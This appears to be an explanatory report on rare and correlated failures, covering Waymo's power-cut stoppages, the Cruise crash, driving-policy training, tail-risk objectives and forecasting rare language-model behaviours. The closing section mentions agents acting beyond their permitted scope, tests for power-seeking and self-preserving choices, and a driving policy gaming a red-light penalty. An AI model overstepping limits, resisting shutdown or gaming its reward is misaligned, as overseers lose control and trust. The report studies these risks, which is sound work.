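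During the power cut, San Francisco had trouble reaching Waymo when it urgently needed cars moved. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, lists three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

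### Why so many cars stopped at once

Failures are *correlated* if one makes others more likely. For example, seven Waymos running much the same software drove into closed freeway lanes on one day. A power cut puts hundreds of such cars in the same rare state within an hour. Human drivers also face the dark traffic signals together, but each decides separately when to go, without waiting for an answer from a shared office.

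The failure rate per vehicle does not reveal this danger. Suppose each of 800 cars gets stuck once in 2,000 hours of driving. If they get stuck independently, one gets stuck every two and a half hours on average, which a small recovery team could handle. If they all get stuck together, no car gets stuck for 2,000 hours, and then all 800 block the streets at once. The number of stoppages per car, or per million miles, is the same in both cases.

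Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet. Let p be the probability that a car needs help at a given moment, n the number of cars, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of cars that need help is then

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent cars, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. With 800 cars and a correlation of 0.01, the bracket is about 9, so the standard deviation of the number of cars needing help is about three times what it would be if the cars were independent. When ρ is positive, the bracket grows with n, so an operator that plans for average demand is more exposed to surges as its fleet expands.

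A simple queue with invented numbers shows how a surge in requests can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. The assistants can answer at most 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, a car drives for an average of 120 minutes between requests. Including the minute it takes to get an answer, each car makes one request every 121 minutes on average. The fleet therefore makes 800 ÷ 121, or about 6.6, requests a minute, and there is almost never a queue.

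Suppose that a power cut reduces the driving time between requests to 10 minutes for every car. If no car had to wait for an answer, the fleet would make 800 ÷ 11, or about 73, requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. Each car therefore gets an answer only once every 800 ÷ 20 = 40 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 30, so about 600 of the 800 cars end up standing in traffic at any moment. About 380 are already standing after the first ten minutes.

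| Situation (invented numbers) | Minutes from request to answer | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 7 |
| Power cut affects 100 cars | 1 | 15 |
| Power cut affects all 800 cars | 30 | 600 |
| The same, with 40 assistants | 10 | 400 |
| The same, with 20 assistants and a tenth as many requests per hour of driving | 1 | 8 |

In this model, the assistants can keep up until the power cut affects about 160 cars. With more cars than that, a queue builds up and doesn't clear. A procedure can therefore work in several small power cuts and still fail in a large one, as Waymo's did. The model leaves out the traffic jams that stationary cars cause, so a real queue could be worse.

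Reducing the number of requests solves the problem, while doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stopped. Waymo chose to reduce requests, and can now tell all its cars about a regional power cut so that they can cross dark intersections without contacting remote assistance, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This removes a human check that Waymo once thought necessary. It also creates another way for the cars to fail together, because a mistaken message could affect the whole fleet.

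The remedy depends on Waymo having correctly identified the cause. Before Waymo explained the backlog, a legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) discussed other possible causes, such as a loss of communications or cars rejecting the assistants' recommendations. It also pointed to a wider weakness in the industry's systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests. Better sorting would not have shortened the average wait in the example, but it could have moved a car blocking a fire engine to the front of the queue.

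### A pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

The third incident involved a single driverless car and took less than ten seconds. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had already walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

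Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if its software had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in the lane. The software sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

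Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical. The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider how that collision might affect its own route. Exponent maintains that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, because the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

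#### From a misread collision to the wrong manoeuvre

Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's protocol required an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but it treated the side impact as less severe and required the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to treat the position as unacceptable.

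The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then moved forward, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The software then detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car. It still had not identified that someone was underneath, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. According to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet if it had not stopped then.

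Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car performed the manoeuvre its designers had specified, but in a situation they had not intended it for.

#### When a safe manoeuvre is unsafe

Such a manoeuvre aims for what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this state does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Pulling over after a minor collision usually protects people, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. But if the collision leaves someone under the car, any movement can injure them further.

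A manoeuvre that is nearly always right can therefore do more harm than good overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pulling over prevents one unit of harm in each of 999 collisions but causes 5,000 units in the thousandth, where a person is trapped. Pulling over is the right choice 99.9% of the time, yet it adds a net 4,000 or so units of harm per 1,000 collisions.

Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car, but it led to a blocked fire engine during the San Francisco power cut, so designers can't solve this by making every car stay where it is. The right fallback depends on the situation, and a car usually needs a fallback because its software has failed to understand it. A short pause may be a better default after a collision, because the harm from waiting grows with time, whereas moving can do serious harm at once. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance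 after a collision is justified even if it disrupts traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move off quickly because earlier cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

Cruise's staff called tracking the pedestrian through this sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", and its chief executive called the crash an "edge case". The exact sequence was very unlikely, and Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without a previous pedestrian injury. But the crash belongs to a much broader class of collisions that other drivers start beside a robotaxi, and Koopman argues that cars must respond reasonably to nearly all such events. If designers judge each detailed scenario separately, they can dismiss every one as too unlikely to matter.

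#### What happened to Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that internet problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly.

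In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the update would have kept the car stationary in the October collision, but that claim covers only one known case.

### Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance

In his essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits. This arrangement is safe only if the car detects when it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has the time and control to act, and makes the right decision.

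#### Knowing when to ask

The Cruise car moved without waiting for help. The flood recall report does not mention a request for help, even though the car had detected water that might be impassable. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars asked for help more often than the available staff could handle. Koopman considers it a huge technical challenge to make a vehicle notice that a situation is unusual, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not trained on. The CoinRun agents that could ask a mentor for help had a related problem, since they mostly asked after they had passed the coin.

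Making cars request assistance more readily helps with this condition, but it also lengthens the queue. When setting the threshold, an operator therefore has to consider how many cars might cross it in the same hour.

#### Understanding the scene

Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet the company first recorded the event as a minor collision, based on information from the remote team, and took two hours to raise it to the most serious category. The first video clip the car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A second, 14-second clip also left out the car dragging the pedestrian. Koopman notes that remote assistants may need to review what happened before a request for help, because a live picture may not show details such as something under the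 wheels.

#### Time and control

When Cruise's remote assistants connected, the car was already pulling over. Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene, but the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, so even faster staff could not have intervened in time. Remote assistance can help in such cases only if the car stays still until someone understands the situation.

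During the power cut, most cars could wait without immediate danger to anyone inside, but there were too few assistants to answer them promptly. Koopman urges companies to plan extra staffing for events that affect many cars at once, including hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

#### Making the right decision

None of the three incidents provides clear evidence about this condition, but a wrong answer contributed to one of Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin. Even a low error rate matters when there are many requests. In the queueing example, assistants answer 1,200 requests an hour at full capacity, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce more than one wrong answer an hour. Pressure to clear a backlog could raise that rate, and the car often cannot detect the mistake.

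### Changes in oversight

After the power cut, Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, said it showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). State regulators questioned Waymo at a conference in January 2026. Its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later shared data on stoppages with the city.

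The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates paid robotaxi rides, also asked Waymo for more information while reviewing an application from the company. In May, Waymo submitted its procedures for keeping riders safe during service disruptions.

Written procedures and fleet-wide messages address the power cut of December 2025, when the company could still communicate with its cars. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and overload the mobile phone network at the same time. Cars without another connection would then receive neither fleet-wide messages nor answers from an assistant.

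## Training driving policies on dangerous situations: imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play

Better training could reduce the number of situations that a driving policy cannot handle without a fallback or remote staff. A policy can copy human drivers, learn from rewards in a simulator, or practise among simulated copies of itself, and the method determines which dangerous situations it learns from. Waymo has not disclosed how much its robotaxis rely on any of these methods, so most of the evidence comes from research policies in simulation.

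### How a copied driver leaves the demonstrated road

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to predict the human driver's action from the state. The recordings mostly contain states that competent driving leads to. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car may drift closer to the kerb than any recorded driver did. The network has no example of how to recover from there, so it is more likely to make another error, which can take the car even further from the recorded states. The policy's own errors therefore cause distribution shift, even if the road stays the same.

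Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the total loss these errors can cause. Suppose an episode has H steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in states the expert visits. Each wrong step adds 1 to the loss. In the worst case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first error.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the bound by asking when the first error happens. The policy makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because it must get the previous t − 1 steps right. It then loses that step and all the remaining ones, or H − t + 1 steps in total. The expected cost is therefore

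Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH²

An episode cannot cost more than H, so the full bound is the smaller of H and εH².

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, εH² is 10, and the exact sum is about 4.9 lost steps. If the policy recovered immediately after each error, it would lose only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps on average. About 90% of episodes contain no error, but the rest lose 51 steps on average. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the expected number of lost steps to about 18.8, nearly four times as many, whereas with immediate recovery it would only double to 0.2.

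The square comes from assuming that the policy never recovers. If it always got back on course within five steps, the cost over 100 steps would be at most about 0.5 and would grow in proportion to the length. Real driving lies between these cases, since a car can usually correct a small drift but can't undo a collision. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the cost of behaviour cloning does grow quadratically, so no proof can rule out quadratic growth for every environment.

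A classic remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for the states it reached, and the learner trains again with these examples added to its dataset. On a real road, this would mean letting an unfinished policy drive into danger to find out what the expert would do there.

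Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, even with expert answers, no method can guarantee that loss grows more slowly than H² in every environment, because the learner may still enter a state that never came up in training and have to guess. But if the learner also knows exactly how each action changes the state, their method guarantees a loss that grows only as H^1.5. For 100 steps, that is a tenth of H², ignoring constants. A driving simulator supplies some of this knowledge, though only as accurately as it models the road.

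### Waymo's test of imitation with a safety reward

A simulator also lets a policy learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving from San Francisco. They split the recordings into ten-second scenes, 6.4 million of them for training. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy π that maximises

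E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected reward in the states that the policy reaches in simulation. The second, weighted by λ, is higher when the policy gives the recorded human actions a high probability. In states that no human demonstrated, the policy learns only from the reward.

The reward R penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer. The researchers left the rest of good driving, such as smooth steering and keeping up with traffic, to imitation.

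To find dangerous scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled scenes. It predicts whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss. They ranked scenes by this prediction, using difficulty as a stand-in for rarity. The table shows the percentage of test scenes in which each policy trained on the hardest tenth of scenes hit something or left the road. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to make its drives resemble human ones.

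| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver (full set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

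Compared with closed-loop imitation, the combined method reduced failures by 38% on the hardest 1% of scenes and by 20% on the hardest half. On the full test set it failed slightly more often, but by no more than the variation between training runs. Adding the reward therefore helped most where demonstrations were probably scarcest. Its effect on easy scenes is less clear. The full set came from separate recordings, and all four policies failed more often on it than on the hardest half, which suggests that the two sets differed in more than difficulty.

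The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. Behaviour cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest scenes after training on all the data, but on 5.79% after training on the hardest tenth. Closed-loop imitation improved by a similar proportion. Training on only the hardest 1% raised behaviour cloning's failure rate to 7.66%, because it left too few examples to copy. With the same data, the combined method failed on 3.61%, because the reward made it less dependent on the number of demonstrations.

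Some of the safety gain may come from more cautious driving. On the full test set, the combined policy covered 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 97% for closed-loop imitation. A car that covers less distance has fewer chances to hit something. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress increased the distance without a major loss of safety.

The simulated road users also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive, where a real driver might have braked. But the combined policy caused 7 collisions by encroaching on another lane, and closed-loop imitation caused none.

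Even the combined policy is far from roadworthy. A failure in 2.81% of ten-second scenes amounts to about one every six minutes.

### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

Training on recordings covers only roads and encounters that someone has already driven through. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained without recordings in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator at Apple called Gigaflow, in which every road user runs the same neural network and learns from its own experience. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

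If all the road users behaved alike, the policy would learn to expect only one kind of driver. Gigaflow creates variety in several ways:

- It stretches, skews and mirrors eight road maps at random, and places up to 150 road users on each.
- It gives each road user its own size, handling and destination, so the same network controls lorries, cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
- It varies how much each one cares about collisions, red lights, comfort and other parts of the reward. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

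The network receives the settings of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to handle drivers whose intentions it isn't given.

Most of this driving is still uneventful. As training progresses, the network predicts the outcomes of ordinary driving so well that it learns almost nothing from them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare how well each action turned out with what the network had predicted, and discard the samples with the smallest differences, up to 80% of the total. This resembles Liu and Feng's proposal to drop ordinary samples, except that it judges importance by prediction error instead of danger. The method would therefore keep a near miss that the network had failed to predict, but could discard a crash that it had predicted accurately.

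The finished policy beat the best specialised policies on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes, which use recordings of real roads. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged only five, all in Waymax, to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In about 56% of the Waymax collisions, the simulated traffic did something the car could not avoid, such as swerving into it. In another 42%, the car was already colliding with something, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began.

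Some of these judgements are open to question. The researchers attribute a fifth of the policy's infractions in CARLA to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car. They consider this a limitation of the benchmark, but real people sometimes dart into the road. The benchmarks also have different standards for good driving. For example, nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations.

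For a separate test inside Gigaflow, the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to prioritise safety, so the policy drove only among careful copies of itself. Under these conditions, it drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police.

The 44,097 Waymax scenes last 8 to 14 seconds each, or roughly 100 to 170 hours in total, so the five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 to 34 hours. Those scenes probably contain more close encounters than ordinary driving, and faulty data contributed to the five collisions. Still, the gap between about a day and 17.5 years is a reason not to treat the 17.5-year figure as an estimate of safety among other kinds of driver.

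### What simulated drivers cannot supply

Self-play left KataGo with errors that its own copies never exploited. Training a driving policy this way has a further problem, because road users have to coordinate. Two copies of the policy can settle on any convention for who goes first, including one that no human follows.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) found such conventions in Gigaflow-style policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. A human on the main road would expect to go first, so a policy that had learned to rely on the other driver's cooperation could cause a crash.

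The policy also exploited a gap in the simulated traffic rules. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and the policy lost reward for crossing it. It sometimes avoided this penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues traced 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA to this manoeuvre.

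Their best driving score on CARLA's standard test routes was 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They used networks a tenth of the size and far less simulated driving, so more training might remove some of the failures. The stop-line result is harder to attribute to scale, because their reward did not penalise failing to give way.

A small amount of human driving data may teach such conventions more easily than a long list of rewards. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for actions that differed from the first network's. Apart from that penalty, the reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

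Among replayed human drivers, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation policy trained on the full Waymo dataset, which contains 52 days of driving. But it left the road more often than self-play alone, in 1.4% of scenes rather than 0.6%, so the share of scenes completed without a collision or road departure barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 30 hours of human data, that share reached 97.6%. The human data thus helped the policy fit in with other drivers, but the smallest useful amount mostly replaced collisions with road departures. In this test too, the replayed drivers could not react to the car.

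#### From object lists to camera images

All these policies receive a ready-made description of the scene, including the position, size and speed of each nearby vehicle. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and Cruise's car misjudged the pedestrian's position at this step. To train an end-to-end system, which drives directly from sensor data, the simulator must also generate that data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect realistic camera images to make each simulated kilometre much more expensive. Their training cost less than $5 per million kilometres, partly because it used no images.

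*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to extend self-play in this direction. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without human demonstrations and generates its driving worlds by program, much as Procgen generates game levels. More varied worlds can familiarise a policy with more dangerous situations, but only those the generator can produce. Gigaflow's road users, for example, observe one another's size, position and speed, so they could not distinguish a school bus with its stop arm out from any other stationary vehicle of that size, however many billions of kilometres they drove.

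PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving software for lorries, says that it also trains its driving policy through self-play. The policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the lorry follows one. Like the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues put around their game agents, this layer still works if the policy has learned something wrong. However, it cannot catch a hazard that the sensors missed or that nobody wrote a check for.

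### Objectives that weight the worst outcomes

Changing the training scenes is one way to give danger more influence. Another is to change what the policy maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, in which a rare disaster almost disappears. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of only the worst outcomes. For a cost C and a chosen fraction α, it is

CVaR = E[C | C ≥ VaR]

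where VaR, the *value at risk*, is the cost that only a fraction α of episodes reach or exceed. (If many episodes have exactly this cost, the average includes just enough of them to make up the fraction.) At α = 1%, CVaR is the average cost of the worst episode in every hundred.

The agent from the start of the report earns 1 point per episode but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that loses 1,000 points. Failures lower its average return by only 0.01 points per episode. Among the worst 1% of episodes, failures are a hundred times as common, or 1 in 1,000, so the average return is 1 − 1,000/1,000 = 0. Failures lower this average by a full point, which is too much for a designer to mistake for noise.

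Estimating that figure from real runs is much harder. At α = 1%, only one run in a hundred contributes to the estimate, so 1,000 runs provide ten outcomes to average. This agent also has a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without a failure, and the estimate would then be 1, the same as for an agent that never fails. A smaller α gives a failure more weight if one appears, but it leaves even fewer runs to learn from, and no objective can give weight to an event that training never samples.

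Training makes the estimate even less reliable. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SteinGate* that the policy changes with every update, so old runs soon no longer reflect its behavior. Runs can also resemble one another, and then they provide less information than their number suggests. An unstable estimate can push training back and forth between excessive caution and serious failures.

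### SteinGate's safety check and its price

Chemingui and colleagues avoid estimating the tail directly. Before training, the designer specifies what an acceptable pattern of costs looks like, including how many episodes should have no cost and how many may reach the safety limit. After each batch of episodes, SteinGate measures how far the observed costs depart from that pattern and calculates

U = (risk under the acceptable pattern) + λ × (measured departure from it)

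The measure, a Stein discrepancy, needs only the observed costs and a formula for the acceptable pattern. If U is within a set limit, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise it only reduces costs. A high reward therefore cannot offset unsafe behavior, as it can when the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward.

The main tests used four simulated navigation tasks in which a robot collects reward while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. Each method trained for 10 million steps, with six repetitions. The table compares SteinGate with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits average cost, and EVO, which fits a statistical model to the largest costs. Each cell gives the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the safety limit, then the average return in those episodes.

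| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8%; 19.21 | 98.8%; 3.68 | 98.7%; 9.77 |
| PointCircle | 77.5%; 47.16 | 99.0%; 44.27 | 99.2%; 46.15 |
| CarGoal | 25.7%; 22.86 | 99.7%; 3.23 | 99.8%; 12.65 |
| CarCircle | 57.8%; 18.24 | 99.5%; 15.64 | 99.7%; 16.77 |

SteinGate stayed within the limit about as often as EVO and had a higher return in every task. Its return was 49% lower than CPO's in PointGoal and 45% lower in CarGoal, but only 2% and 8% lower in the two circle tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, because CPO is designed to keep the average cost below the limit, not the cost of each episode. A policy can meet that goal and still exceed the limit in many episodes.

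SteinGate also records any cost above the limit as equal to the limit, so an episode that exceeds it by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it a thousandfold. The check therefore responds to how often the policy breaks the limit but not by how much, whereas CVaR reflects both. For a car, a scraped bumper and a death would count the same if both exceeded the limit.

The violations in these tests were not very rare either. SteinGate still broke the limit in 0.2% to 1.3% of episodes. In one experiment, Chemingui and colleagues ran the check on batches of 8, 16 or 32 episodes and found that it kept costs under control at all three sizes. But a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes has only about a 0.03% chance of appearing in a batch of 32. A batch without that failure looks the same as one from a policy that cannot fail in that way.

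A tail-sensitive objective is more useful if the simulator also produces the dangerous condition more often and importance sampling corrects for the changed frequency. But the engineers must already know which condition to make more frequent, as with Frank and colleagues' network links.

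## Language-model agents: rare failures at the scale of deployment

A failure too rare to appear in SteinGate's small batches could happen thousands of times a day in a widely used language model. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), most tests of language models use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per query would happen about 10,000 times.

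A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text and then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. A language-model agent also uses tools, for example to run code or search the web. Its state contains all the text so far, including what the tools returned, and its policy is the model, which determines what the agent writes or does next.

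### Why tests miss what happens in use

Tests can also miss failures because their tasks are too short. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each step. Its chance of making at least one is 0.2% in a 20-step test and 18% in a 2,000-step task. These figures assume that the risk per step stays the same, but a long task can also lead to states that no short test reaches. After hours of work, an agent may be building on its own earlier mistakes, much as a driving policy trained by imitation drifts away from the situations in its demonstrations.

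Users also write things that no tester thought of, and some look for inputs that make the model fail, as the attackers did with KataGo. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents acted beyond their permitted scope. These may have been rare-state failures, but an agent might also overstep its limits in familiar situations because its training rewarded finishing the task more than respecting those limits.

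### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying, so one harmless answer does not show how likely a harmful one is. Jones and colleagues therefore measure a query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probabilities in a test can help forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of queries.

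The method converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value tends towards one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which has this straight-line tail.

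Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (Jones and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from their previous equation.) To find a and b, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

As a simplified example, suppose the line passes through two points from a test of 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The slope a is then about −5.68, and b is about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q(n) is about −1.41 and the forecast probability is about 1.7%.

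| Number of queries, n | Probability that one query in n exceeds | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.0001% | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 10^−1.78 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 10^−1.19 |

Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably produce no bad answers, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one with about a 6.5% chance of a bad answer.

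A bad answer can be likely even if no single query is dangerous. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

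The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and a forecast that is too low may lead developers to release an unsafe model.

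Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can compute without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword.

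Repeated sampling would take much longer for agents. If each task takes an hour, running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 hours of agent time. Even then, a task with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would most likely not fail in any of its 100 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest spending fewer runs on queries that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous. They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not show what an agent would do in a real task.

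The larger samples were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Nobody has checked the forecasts against billions of queries, because measuring the true values at that scale would cost too much.

### Earlier work on outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a rare output occurs, rather than how dangerous the worst query will be. The researchers used language models with only one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs by fixed rules and estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

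One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs likely to produce the token and reweights the results. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such an input. Its best version splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

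Importance sampling was more accurate, but it fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random.

The better method also depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, while the pairing method tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton's error measure penalises underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the error is

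p/q − log(p/q) − 1

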